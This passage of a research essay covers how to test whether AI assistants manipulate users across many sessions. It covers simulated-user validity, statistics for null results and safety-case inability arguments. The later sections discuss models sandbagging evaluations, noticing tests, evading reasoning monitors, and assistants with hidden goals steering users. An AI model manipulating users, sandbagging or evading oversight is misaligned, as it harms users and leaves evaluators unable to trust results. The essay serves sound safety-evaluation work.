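The total would be about $500 at a tenth of those prices and about $26,000 at five times those prices. If the assistant wrote 1,000 tokens of private reasoning before each reply, the total would rise by $3,000. If both sides kept full transcripts instead of notes, the total would reach about $28,000, before any discount for rereading the same text. At the rates the DeepMind team paid, twenty sessions with 1,000 people would cost about $186,000.

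Simulated users cost little enough to allow elicitation that isn't practical with people. A developer could write 50 strategies for gaining someone's trust, run each one 100 times for about $26,000 in total, and study the most successful in detail.

But a thousand runs are not a thousand people. Suppose the final shift in belief varies between personas with a standard deviation of 10 points, and between runs of the same persona with a standard deviation of 5. The uncertainty in the average is:

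standard error = √(10² / number of personas + 5² / number of runs)

The standard error is 5.0 points with four personas and 250 runs each, and 0.35 points with 1,000 personas and one run each. Both designs use the same number of tokens, but a mistake in one of four personas would affect a quarter of the runs. It is better to write many personas and run some of them several times to measure how much a single persona's results vary.

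### What compressed time leaves out

The scripts by Myakala and colleagues leave at least 24 simulated hours between sessions, but nothing happens in that time. A model playing the woman in the savings example might read that a day has passed and start the next session with her notes intact. A real person would have forgotten most of the assistant's arguments by then, and might remember only that it had been kind.

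A real user also talks to other people between sessions. If an AI had spent a week persuading her to put money in a fund, one sceptical remark from her sister could undo that persuasion. A simulated user has no such conversations unless a researcher adds them, and the researcher must then decide how often the sister calls and how convincing she is.

Daily life also affects a person's relationship with the assistant. Someone who gets a job offer may stop opening the app, and someone who has a bad week may open it every night. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's enthusiasm for warm AIs declined over twenty sessions. Simply putting a later date in the instructions of the model playing the user won't reproduce this decline.

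Researchers can simulate some of what happens to a real user between sessions by deleting parts of the simulated user's notes at random, adding events from a list, or moving her rating part of the way back to its starting point after each simulated day. The size of that daily step would determine how much of a change in her rating lasts. Researchers would have to guess it, because the follow-up studies provide little evidence about gaps as short as a day.

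## Whether simulated users respond as people do

Suppose a developer runs the savings example 1,000 times with simulated users, and the user moves her money in 40 of the runs. The result is informative about real people only if the simulated users respond to three weeks of kindness and advice roughly as people would. The difference between how simulated users and real people behave in the same conversation is called the sim-to-real gap. To measure it, researchers have to collect data from both.

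### A rating after every message

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes PersuasionTrace, a platform that records a person's belief after every message from an AI trying to change it. A participant first rates a claim, such as "Social media are making people stupid", from 0 to 100. GPT-5 then argues for the side the person leans against. It is told to build rapport and is allowed to lie. Most conversations had four turns, and each person took part in only one conversation.

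The team found two patterns among the 84 people who discussed the claim about social media. Forty-four people barely moved, ending an average of 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. The other 40 shifted a lot early on and then partly returned, ending an average of 44 points closer. A simulator in which every user moved 23 points would match the average across all 84 people but would not reproduce either pattern.

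The evidence that people fall into two groups is weak. The team set the clustering algorithm to look for two groups, so it would have returned two even if people's shifts had varied smoothly. All 84 people also discussed the same claim. But the ratings show that people differ widely and that some of an early shift can fade within a few minutes, and a good simulator should reproduce both.

### A simulated user with a network of beliefs

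Moore and colleagues compared two prompted language models with a simulated user whose beliefs are stored outside the language model in a Bayesian network, a set of linked claims that each have a probability. One claim might be that short video feeds reduce attention span. If its probability rises, the network also raises the probability that social media make people stupid.

One language model generates the supporting claims and the links between them, and the probabilities come from a second model's answers. The networks therefore reflect what is plausible according to the models, and no survey of people was used to build them. Each time the AI sends a message, the simulator goes through three steps.

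1. A language model splits the message into separate arguments. For each argument, it judges which claims are relevant, which way the argument pushes, and how much it relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.
2. A fixed rule updates the probabilities.
3. A language model writes the user's reply, based on the updated beliefs.

The rule for the second step has three parts:

f = φ × r / 3

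u = 2 × (p − 0.5)

multiplier = 1 + f·u if u is positive, or 1 / (1 + f·|u|) if u is negative

Here r is the argument's relevance to a claim, from 0 to 1, and p is the direction of its push, with 0.5 as neutral. The force φ depends on the simulated user as well as the argument, because some respond only to logic and others only to emotion or authority. The program multiplies the odds of the claim by the result.

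Suppose an argument has r = 0.9, p = 0.9 and φ = 2. Then f is 0.6, u is 0.8 and the multiplier is 1.48. If a simulated user gave the claim about attention span a 40% probability, the argument raises the odds from about 0.67 to 0.99, which is a probability of about 50%. If the user's network puts the main claim at 70% when feeds reduce attention span and 30% when they don't, the user's belief in the main claim rises from 46% to about 50%.

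This rule was designed for one short conversation and has two drawbacks over several sessions. It includes no forgetting, so if a program saved the network between sessions, each shift would last in full, which means retention would be 1 in the formula for accumulation. Repetition could also be far too effective. If the first step scored the same argument the same way each time, hearing it five times would take the simulated user from 40% to 83%, whereas a real person would probably get bored or annoyed.

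Moore and colleagues say that the network also leaves out social influences on persuasion, such as how much the user trusts the speaker. An assistant that had spent three weeks befriending the user would therefore have little advantage over a stranger making the same arguments.

### What a human-likeness score of 81 means

GPT-5.4 then read conversations and belief ratings and scored how human the user seemed from 0 to 100. The network-based user scored 81, real people 80 and a plainly prompted model 65. Adding a description of the network's structure to the prompt did not make the model seem more human, as it scored 64.

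These scores measure how humanlike each user appears to GPT-5.4, the judge. Real people scored 80 out of 100, slightly below the simulator. The judge may give higher scores to users whose beliefs change in small, sensible steps than to someone whose belief jumps 40 points after one message.

A more direct test compared simulated users with specific people. The 84 participants had also rated the supporting claims, so the team could give a simulated user one person's starting beliefs and then compare their final beliefs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.143 for the network-based user and 0.145 for each of the prompted ones. The team treats the ranking as a pilot result because the differences are so small.

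All three simulators came closer to the person's final beliefs than another person with similar starting beliefs did (0.151). This is a low bar, because a simulator can clear it without reproducing any of the variation between people. Suppose that equal numbers of people move by 0, 20 and 40 points. A simulator that always moves 20 points has an average error of 13.3 points, compared with 17.8 for a randomly chosen person.

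The clearest difference came from a "naive" persuader that only stated, at every turn, that the claim was true or that it was false. Both prompted models' ratings moved further on average in response to this persuader than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, a prompted model's rating stayed at 3 out of 100 when GPT-5 argued, but rose from 3 to 92 when the naive persuader repeated its sentence. The network-based user's ratings moved less for the naive persuader than for GPT-5.

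None of the human groups in the study talked to the naive persuader, so the study did not test the reasonable expectation that people would resist a repeated sentence. Real people might give in too, if only to end the conversation.

### Arguments that changed a real person's mind

On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds publicly mark the reply that persuaded them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used these marks to build 3,016 pairs of replies. Each pair answers the same post, but only one reply changed the poster's view. They then had eight language models play the poster and say whether each reply had changed their mind.

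The models misjudged 41% to 46% of the replies, where random guessing would misjudge half. They erred in different directions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of the replies that had failed to persuade the real poster. GLM-4.7 accepted only 27% of those, but it rejected 62% of the replies that had succeeded.

The wording of the task mattered as much as the choice of model. When the researchers asked the models to predict as outside observers whether the poster would change their view, all eight became harder to persuade, and Gemini accepted only 17% of the failed replies. In a manipulation test, a second model that estimates the simulated user's belief from the transcript might therefore report much less change than the simulated user does.

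Models and people also differed in which appeals persuaded them. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42% of the posters but only 24% of the models, though there were only about 60 such replies. Replies that appealed to credibility, such as the writer's expertise, generally did better with models than with people. In PersuasionTrace, people changed their views slightly less when GPT-5 tried to establish its own credibility, although that result comes from 32 people and is barely significant. A test with simulated users could therefore overstate the danger from an assistant that poses as a financial expert and understate the danger from one that appeals to emotion.

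The eight models agreed with one another considerably more than they did with people. A developer who gets the same result from five simulators may be seeing an error that all five share.

Some forum posters may have changed their minds without marking a reply, and the models had no information about the posters beyond the posters' own writing. Chen and colleagues also tested only single replies from strangers, which involve no relationship.

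### Users who are too easy to talk to

The largest comparison of simulated and real users is about customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, then had 31 simulators play the same customers with the same AI agent. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

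The simulators made the agent's job easier by giving all the details of their problem at once, being more polite than people and complaining less. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

Zhou and colleagues combined six measures into an index from 0 to 100. Four cover how the user behaves, one covers how closely the agent's success rate with simulated users matches its success rate with people, and one covers how closely simulated users' ratings of the agent match people's ratings. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7, and the best simulator scored 76.0. More capable models were not reliably better simulators.

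In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) found a similar lack of friction when simulated users stood in for people in everyday chatbot use. They took about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from travel to mental health, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while prompted models wrote between 309 and 2,102. The simulated users also praised the chatbot more and told it more about their relationships, past and plans.

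When a model had a detailed persona written for the task, such as an adult with newly diagnosed diabetes, the kinds of personal information it disclosed were less like those real users disclose than when it was told only to be a human user. This happened with all three models that the researchers tested both ways. Manipulation tests usually need detailed personas, so their simulated users may confide too readily, giving an assistant that tries to exploit their weaknesses more information to use.

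### Prompts or training

Zhou and colleagues tried to make simulated users act more like people by rewriting the simulators' prompt based on the study's findings. On 50 tasks, some behaviour became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer (2026), in *AUTOSIM*, had more success with training. They studied people who search for information by talking to a system, and measured realism with a classifier that tries to tell real messages from simulated ones. The classifier's score is the chance that it correctly ranks a random real message against a random simulated one, so 0.5 means it can't tell them apart. The score was at least 0.85 with every prompt they tried. After they trained a model on real users' messages and then on its own most convincing imitations, the score fell to 0.45.

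The training also made the evaluation more accurate. When real users' searches found little, a prompted simulator overestimated the quality of the results by 0.136 on a 0-to-1 scale. Telling it to be brief reduced the error to 0.087, and training reduced it to 0.014, which was not distinguishable from zero.

Training a simulated user on real conversations doesn't guarantee that it will be realistic in a new setting. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the user model that Naous and colleagues trained on real ChatGPT conversations came closest to real users overall, but some of the real conversations in the study came from the same public collection as the training data. In the customer-service tasks, the model scored only 62.0, below most of the prompted models, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. A model trained on everyday chats may be no better at playing someone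 an AI has been befriending for three weeks. Training it for that would require records of such relationships, ideally with belief ratings, and few exist.

### What these errors do to a manipulation test

| How simulated users differ from people | Where researchers found it | Likely error in measured manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| They give in to repeated assertions | Moore and colleagues, prompted models | Too high, most of all for clumsy manipulators |
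| They reveal more about themselves | Liu and colleagues | Too high, because the AI has more to exploit |
| They complain less | Zhou and colleagues | Too high |
| They discount purely emotional appeals | Chen and colleagues | Too low for guilt, fear and affection |
| Their trust in the speaker can't grow | Moore and colleagues, belief network | Too low for relationship-building |

Comparing the manipulative assistant with a neutral one removes only some errors. If simulated users become more positive about the fund in every conversation, whatever the assistant says, subtracting the neutral assistant's result cancels that drift. But if they agree too readily with recommendations, the error remains, because only the manipulative assistant makes recommendations.

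Errors in opposite directions can also cancel and make a bad simulator look accurate. Suppose an assistant moves real people by 10 points over three weeks, 4 through its arguments and 6 through the relationship. A simulated user who is too easily persuaded and never gets attached might also move by 10 points, all through arguments. A researcher would conclude that the simulator works. If the next model is twice as good at building relationships, people will move by 16 points, but the simulated user will still move by 10.

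None of these studies measured whether simulated users become attached to an AI as people do. A model prompted to play a lonely person would probably write that it will miss the assistant, but that would not show that it is more likely to do what the assistant asks.

Developers often need only a ranking, such as whether a new model is more manipulative than the last one, but in Moore and colleagues' experiments these errors changed the rankings too. Five leading language models and the naive persuader each argued with the three simulated users. The naive persuader ranked first of the six with one prompted user, second with the other, and last with the network-based user. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also much less persuasive with the network-based user than with the other two.

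Rankings can be more stable in other fields. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a simulator that ranked search systems much as expert assessors did, even without a persona. But those rankings depend on judging whether a passage is relevant, which doesn't require a model to act like a person, whereas the outcome of a manipulation test is the simulated user's reaction.

### Correcting simulations with a small human sample

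A common approach is to check that a simulator reproduces some human results and then use it alone on related questions. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, argue that this offers no statistical guarantee. They describe a project that repeated 156 psychology and management experiments with language models. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in the original studies, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. The 81% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models respond as people do, because a simulator that finds effects almost everywhere will reproduce most of the real ones.

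A simulator can match people's average response and still get the difference between conditions wrong. Suppose people move 8 points with a warm assistant and 4 with a neutral one, while simulated users move 6 with each. The simulator's overall average is correct, but it shows no effect of warmth.

The alternative is to study some people, simulate those same people, and use the differences to correct a larger simulation. Hullman and colleagues describe several versions. One of them, prediction-powered inference, estimates an average like this:

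estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for a larger group)

In a hypothetical trial, 100 people move by an average of 4 points over a month. Their simulated versions, built from their answers to the baseline survey, move 9 points, and another 10,000 simulated people move 10. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4 − (9 − 10) = 5 points. The simulator exaggerates everyone's shift, but this cancels out because it affects both simulated averages. The remaining 1-point difference suggests that these 100 people were slightly harder to move than the larger group. Researchers choose λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, and a low value gives the simulations little weight.

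The gain in precision from adding simulated users depends on how well the simulator predicts which people will shift more than others. If ρ is the correlation between people's shifts and those of their simulated versions, and the simulated group is very large, n people give about the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) people would without simulation. With a correlation of 0.35, 100 people give the precision of 114, and with 0.9 they give the precision of 526.

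The gains from adding simulated responses have been small so far. In one study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. In another, which used 100 human responses, the gain was up to 14%. Both gains are about what a correlation of 0.35 between simulated and human responses would produce.

Such gains might not cover the cost of the simulations. The twenty-session trial described earlier needed 920 people per group. With a correlation of 0.35 and ten simulated users per participant, it would need about 820, saving roughly $37,000 in pay across two groups. But it would also need about 18,000 simulation runs, including one simulating each participant, which would cost about $90,000 at $5 a run. The simulations would be worth running only with a much cheaper model or a much better simulator.

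The correction also rests on assumptions that a manipulation trial could easily break:

- The people and the larger simulated group must represent the same population. If the people are paid volunteers and the simulated group stands for the whole public, researchers have to reweight the data, which works only for traits they have measured.
- The simulator must not have learned from the answers of the people used to correct it.
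- There must be enough people to estimate the simulator's error reliably. The guarantee holds over many samples, and any single small sample can still mislead.
- In a version called design-based supervised learning, researchers must know the chance that each simulated case had of also being in the human sample.

The last assumption rules out the cases where simulation is most useful. Researchers simulate an assistant that isolates a bereaved man from his family because they could never test this on real people. Such a case has no chance of being in the human sample, so there are no human data to correct the simulated result.

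### The same people over weeks

None of these validation studies followed the same people over days or weeks and compared them with their simulated versions. Hullman and colleagues describe the closest project, in which researchers interviewed 1,000 people in depth and built a simulation of each. The simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did when they answered again two weeks later. This tests whether a simulation reproduces someone's settled opinions, whereas a manipulation test depends on how those opinions change.

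Existing human data could fill part of this gap. The best candidate is the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which used an open-weight model, so another team could run the same assistants with simulated users. A good simulator should show the warm assistants' advantage falling from 11 points to 4, sadness rising as the month ends, and roughly one in four users growing sadder while liking the AI less. The political follow-up studies could be used to test forgetting, since a simulated user should keep about a third to a half of a shift in views after a month and much less after ten.

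If the individual records from *Talk2AI* are available, researchers could also use its four weekly ratings to test simulators, building a simulated version of each person from the first two weeks and predicting the last two. Most people's ratings changed little from week to week, so a program that repeated the previous week's rating would probably do well. A simulator should beat that program before anyone trusts it to predict change.

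Researchers would also have to decide whether the simulated user reads the messages the AI sent to the real person or has a new conversation with the AI. The original messages may respond to things the simulated user never said. A new conversation may diverge from the real one, and the company may already have withdrawn the original model. Running both versions would show how much the choice matters. If the trial's results have been published, a newer model used as the simulator may have seen them in training and could repeat them without being able to predict how people respond. New trials could avoid this by keeping some participants' records private until the simulators had made their predictions.

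Passing all these tests would show only that a simulator can predict how people respond to fairly harmless assistants. To extend the check, researchers could use the simulator to predict how many people in each group of the four-group trial would agree, then run the trial with small amounts of bonus money at stake.

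## What a negative result can show about a model's inability to manipulate

Suppose that in the four-group trial, people who spent three weeks with the warm assistant are no more likely to stake their bonus money than people in any other group. The developer would like to conclude that its model can't manipulate anyone. It can make this claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. In the part called an inability argument, the developer claims that the model couldn't cause a given harm even if it tried.

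*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an inability argument would work for manipulation. The paper focuses on an AI that manipulates its developer's employees, but much of the reasoning also applies to customers.

In the direct version of the argument, the developer puts the model in situations that resemble its real use, gives it strong incentives to manipulate, and shows that it still can't. Safety training usually teaches a model not to manipulate, so the developer has to get around that training. It can use a version trained only to follow instructions, train the model further to manipulate, or write prompts that defeat its refusals. Dassanayake and colleagues say that realistic tests need human participants. Their example of a pass mark is 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task.

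In the indirect version, the developer shows that the model lacks a skill that manipulation requires. The paper lists awareness of its own situation, planning, and theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe and feel). Dassanayake and colleagues consider this version weaker because it assumes the list covers every way a model could manipulate someone. The indirect version seems especially weak when the operator is dishonest. In the savings example, the model would not need to plan anything if the company wrote the plan itself: questions about job interviews in the first week, sympathy over the neighbour in the second, and the fund in the third.

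### What developers test now

Google calls its threshold "Harmful manipulation level 1". By Google's definition, a model reaches it if talking to it can change what people think and do "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations that the company has identified, and if additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably follow. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced the level in September 2025, and Google still labels it exploratory. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, reports that version 3.1 of Google's framework, from April 2026, was still the newest in late September.

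"Additional" harm means harm that would not happen without generative AI, so the natural comparison is with leaflets, websites or a human salesman. Google does not put a number on "substantially" or specify how many sessions a test should cover. It also sets a lower alert threshold to identify models that may reach the level before the next full assessment. Google requires a safety case before publicly releasing a model that reaches the level, but not for one it assesses as below it, so a mistaken negative result would have serious consequences.

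The experiments by Akbulut and colleagues expand on the methods and results in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Each participant had one conversation. King says that Google plans to extend this research to audio, video, images and AI agents, and is exploring how to study more sensitive subjects. She does not list repeated contact among the plans.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which assesses the company's newest flagship model, has a chapter on manipulation that includes sections on elicitation and independent external testing. In the report's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google says it can't rule out that the model, without safeguards, is approaching thresholds for cyberattacks, biological information and evading human oversight. The summary does not list manipulation among them.

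xAI assesses harmful manipulation under its own framework, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Akbulut and colleagues also cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to manipulation or related ideas, but such a reference does not commit a company to testing for it.

### "No significant effect" is not "no effect"

A significance test shows whether the data would be surprising if the AI had no effect. A nonsignificant result can mean that the effect is zero or that the trial was too small to detect it. In the policy tasks that Akbulut and colleagues ran, the difference in donations was not statistically significant, but the best estimate was that the odds of donating money were 25% higher after a conversation with the model than after reading the cards.

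Equivalence testing checks whether the data rule out an effect large enough to matter. Researchers first choose the smallest effect that would matter in practice, called the smallest effect of interest. They then usually calculate a 90% confidence interval for the effect. If the whole interval lies between minus and plus the smallest effect of interest, they can say that any effect is too small to matter. For manipulation, only the upper end of the interval needs to fall below the smallest effect of interest, because the concern is that an assistant will steer people toward its own fund, not away from it.

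The trials in this table are invented. Each compares an assistant with a hidden goal to a neutral one by measuring changes in people's opinions on a 100-point scale. These changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the smallest effect of interest is 3 points.

| People per group | Measured effect | 90% interval | Significantly above zero? | Rules out 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | −3.6 to 9.6 | No | No |
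| 1,000 | 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.3 to 2.7 | Yes | Yes |

A company could report no significant effect for either trial in the first two rows, but only the trial with 1,000 people per group supports the argument that the model can't manipulate people. The largest trial found an effect but still ruled out one as large as 3 points.

The number of people needed per group is:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 0.84)² × SD² / (smallest effect of interest − true effect)²

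The 1.645 replaces the 1.96 in the earlier formulas because the test is one-sided. With a standard deviation of 20 and a smallest effect of interest of 3 points, each group needs about 550 people if the assistant has no effect, and about 1,240 if its true effect is 1 point. Halving the smallest effect of interest to 1.5 points would raise the 550 to about 2,200. The same approach works for gradual steering, with the smallest slope that matters in place of the expected slope.

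Researchers have to choose the smallest effect of interest before they see the data. Otherwise, a developer whose interval reaches 4.1 points could then decide that only effects above 5 points matter. They also have to consider how many people the model will reach. A 3-point shift in one person's opinion of a fund is trivial, but the same average shift across a whole electorate could decide a close vote.

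### When nobody complies

Some outcomes are so rare or serious that a trial may record none. If none of the 22 people in the romance-baiting study by Gressel and colleagues had installed the AI's app, the AI's true success rate could still have been well above zero.

If the true rate is p, the chance that all n people refuse is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For 22 people it is 12.7%, because 0.873^22 is about 0.05. For larger trials, 3/n gives nearly the same answer.

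| People, none of whom comply | True rate could be as high as | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate | Pay for 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 12.7% | Over 99% | $4,100 |
| 100 | 3.0% | Over 99% | $18,600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 78% | $186,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 14% | $1.9 million |

If an AI succeeds with 0.3% of people, the chance that it fails with everyone in a group of 500 is 0.997^500, or about 22%, so it has about a 78% chance of at least one success. The 0.3% is the worst rate that fits the data, and the true rate may be much lower, but an argument that the AI can't manipulate people has to cover the worst case.

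Dassanayake and colleagues suggest a pass mark of 99% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%. Meeting it takes 4,603 people if there are no successes, or about 6,600 if there is one. Paying 4,603 people for 20 sessions each would cost about $860,000, and a developer would have to meet the pass mark separately for every task.

For fraud, the smallest success rate of interest could be the rate at which fraud becomes profitable. At the token prices assumed earlier, running the assistant's side of twenty sessions costs about $2.40. If each victim loses $20,000, a fraudster breaks even when 0.012% of targets pay. Ruling out that rate would take a trial of about 25,000 people in which nobody complied. If finding people and hiding the money brought the cost to $100 a target, the fraudster would need 0.5% of them to pay, and a trial of about 600 people in which nobody complied would be enough.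 Better estimates of what fraud costs could save a developer millions of dollars in testing.

The calculation for zero successes works only for actions that people would almost never take anyway. If 5% of people would install an app for a stranger, some people in every group will install it, so the useful number is the difference between groups. Showing that the AI adds less than one percentage point to that 5% takes about 5,900 people per group, assuming its true effect is zero.

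### What else the result has to survive

Even a large trial can miss a real ability if the testers don't try hard enough to bring it out. In the health experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, the model told to use manipulative tactics got significantly more people to switch supplements than the cards did, but the model given only a covert goal did not. A developer who had tested only the covert goal would have reported a null result.

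The trial may also stop too early. With a push of 3 points a session and retention of 0.9, the total shift in the earlier example was 12.3 points after five sessions and 26.4 after twenty. If the smallest effect of interest were 15 points, the model would pass a one-week trial and fail a four-week one. Researchers can check whether the gap between the groups is still growing in the last few sessions. If it is, the negative result does not apply to anyone who keeps talking to the AI for longer than the trial lasted.

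Excluding vulnerable people, as the romance-baiting team did, can hide an effect completely. Suppose 1% of the public is so isolated that 30% of them would send their savings to an AI, and nobody else would. The overall rate would be 0.3%, but a trial that screened these people out would find no successes however many others it recruited. Using harmless requests adds to the uncertainty.

A null result also goes out of date. Google reassesses a later version of a model if it has meaningful new abilities that could undermine the case for its safety, which it judges from the model's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks. But GPT-5.4's score in the simulations by Yue and colleagues suggests that manipulation does not always follow general ability, so a new version could become more manipulative without a large rise in its general scores. A product could also become more manipulative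 with no change to the model, for example if the company gave it a longer memory. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend stricter pass marks for indirect arguments to allow for such additions.

The hardest problem is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Dassanayake and colleagues discuss sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to avoid further restrictions. They point out that deceiving evaluators about an ability to manipulate is itself a form of manipulation. They suggest several checks:

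- Vary the setting and the signs of monitoring. A model that suddenly performs better when it seems unobserved was probably holding back.
- Add random noise to the model's parameters. Performance normally declines gradually as the noise increases, but a sandbagging model may improve at first, because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the ability.
- Force variation in the model's answers, which makes it hard to underperform consistently.

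They say that none of these checks gives complete assurance. Running them with people for four weeks each would be very expensive. Simulated users write longer and more polite messages than real people, which may make it obvious to the model that it is being tested. thezvi writes that Gemini 4 Argon is much more aware of being evaluated than earlier models, although the evidence on how much this affects its results is mixed. The model can also often get around monitoring of its written reasoning when it has an incentive to, though it then does somewhat worse on hard tasks.

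Researchers can check whether a trial can detect manipulation by including a group that should show an effect. Dassanayake and colleagues recommend comparing the AI with people. If trained human persuaders work with the same kind of participants for three weeks and also have no effect, the task is probably too hard or the participants too guarded, and the AI's failure is very weak evidence that it can't manipulate people.

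### A programme in four stages

No single method can deal with all of these problems, but researchers could combine methods so that each makes up for some of the others' weaknesses.

The developer would begin with the $26,000 search described earlier, which tries 50 strategies on simulated users, and pass the best few to the next stage. Simulations tend to underestimate the effect of emotional appeals and trust, so the developer should also pass on one or two strategies from people who know how fraudsters work, even if those strategies score badly on simulated users. The developer should use a version of the model with as little safety training as possible. If the last few strategies tried still improve on the best score, the search has not gone far enough.

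A small trial would then compare people with their simulated versions, mainly to check whether the simulations predict how people respond. Testing three strategies and a neutral assistant on 100 people each, for twenty sessions, would cost about $74,000 in participant pay. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 8 points or more. If the strategy that ranked lowest in simulation clearly works best on people, the simulations were a poor guide and the developer has to repeat the first stage.

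The large trial would test the strongest strategy against the neutral assistant, with 1,240 people in each group and about $460,000 in pay. This sample is large enough to rule out an effect of 3 points if the true effect is no more than 1 point. If the trial ended with a serious request and nobody in the treated group agreed to it, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.24%. Adding the stranger and cold groups, or trained human persuaders, would cost more. The developer should publish the smallest effect of interest, the strategies and the analysis plan in advance.

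After release, panels and usage logs would show what the trials missed, such as long-term use, vulnerable people and unforeseen uses. Google monitors its products after release and may update its risk assessments as a result. A panel of 2,000 users with no severe cases would rule out a rate above about 0.15% in ordinary use, but it would provide little evidence about what the model could do for a dishonest operator.

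| Stage | Result that defeats the claim | Result that leaves it unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | None, because simulated users are too unreliable | New strategies keep raising the best score |
| Small trial | The whole interval for one strategy is above the smallest effect of interest | Simulated users rank the strategies differently from people |
| Large trial | The whole interval is above the smallest effect of interest | The interval includes the smallest effect of interest, or the gap is still growing at the last session |
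| Panels and logs | Confirmed cases are more common than the upper bound allows | Nobody collected the data needed to link one person's sessions |

The large trial can only support the kind of claim that puts an upper limit on the model's success rate, in this case that it succeeds with fewer than 0.24% of people. A single confirmed case after release would be consistent with that limit, but it would disprove the claim that the model could never manipulate anyone.

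When a new version appears, the developer can rerun the simulations on both the old and new models within days. If the new model does clearly better, the earlier result no longer covers it, and the developer should repeat the trials.

### A determined campaign

None of these methods tests what a serious criminal or a hostile government would do. They could spend a year on one person, use phone calls and fake documents as well as text, and drop anyone who became suspicious. They could also try to ruin their target, which no ethics board would allow in a study. Google acknowledges part of this problem, saying that others may put far more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company puts into assessing them.

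I think the objection is right about any claim that a model *could not* manipulate people. The developer should make a narrower claim, for example that the model's success rate was below 0.24% among adults recruited online, over twenty sessions, with the listed strategies and up to £20 at stake. Readers can then see how far those conditions are from a year-long fraud. The trials give much stronger evidence of danger than of safety. If an assistant persuades people to risk £20 under an ethics board's restrictions, the developer learns before release that it has an ability a criminal could develop further.

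Safeguards have to cover the risk that the trials can't measure. Google recommends only moderately strict security for models that reach its manipulation threshold, partly because it expects harm to develop slowly and society to have workable defences against it. That is plausible if someone notices in time, such as a sister who hears about an investment fund or a bank that questions a transfer. A company that reviews only single conversations probably wouldn't notice manipulation spread over many sessions.

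Records of real fraud can supply some of the evidence that experiments can't. Suppose police seize the messages of a gang that used the model to contact 10,000 people, and find that 40 of those people paid. The success rate is 0.4%, above the 0.24% in the developer's claim. The investigators would need to count everyone the gang contacted, including those it dropped after a day, or the rate would look higher than it was.
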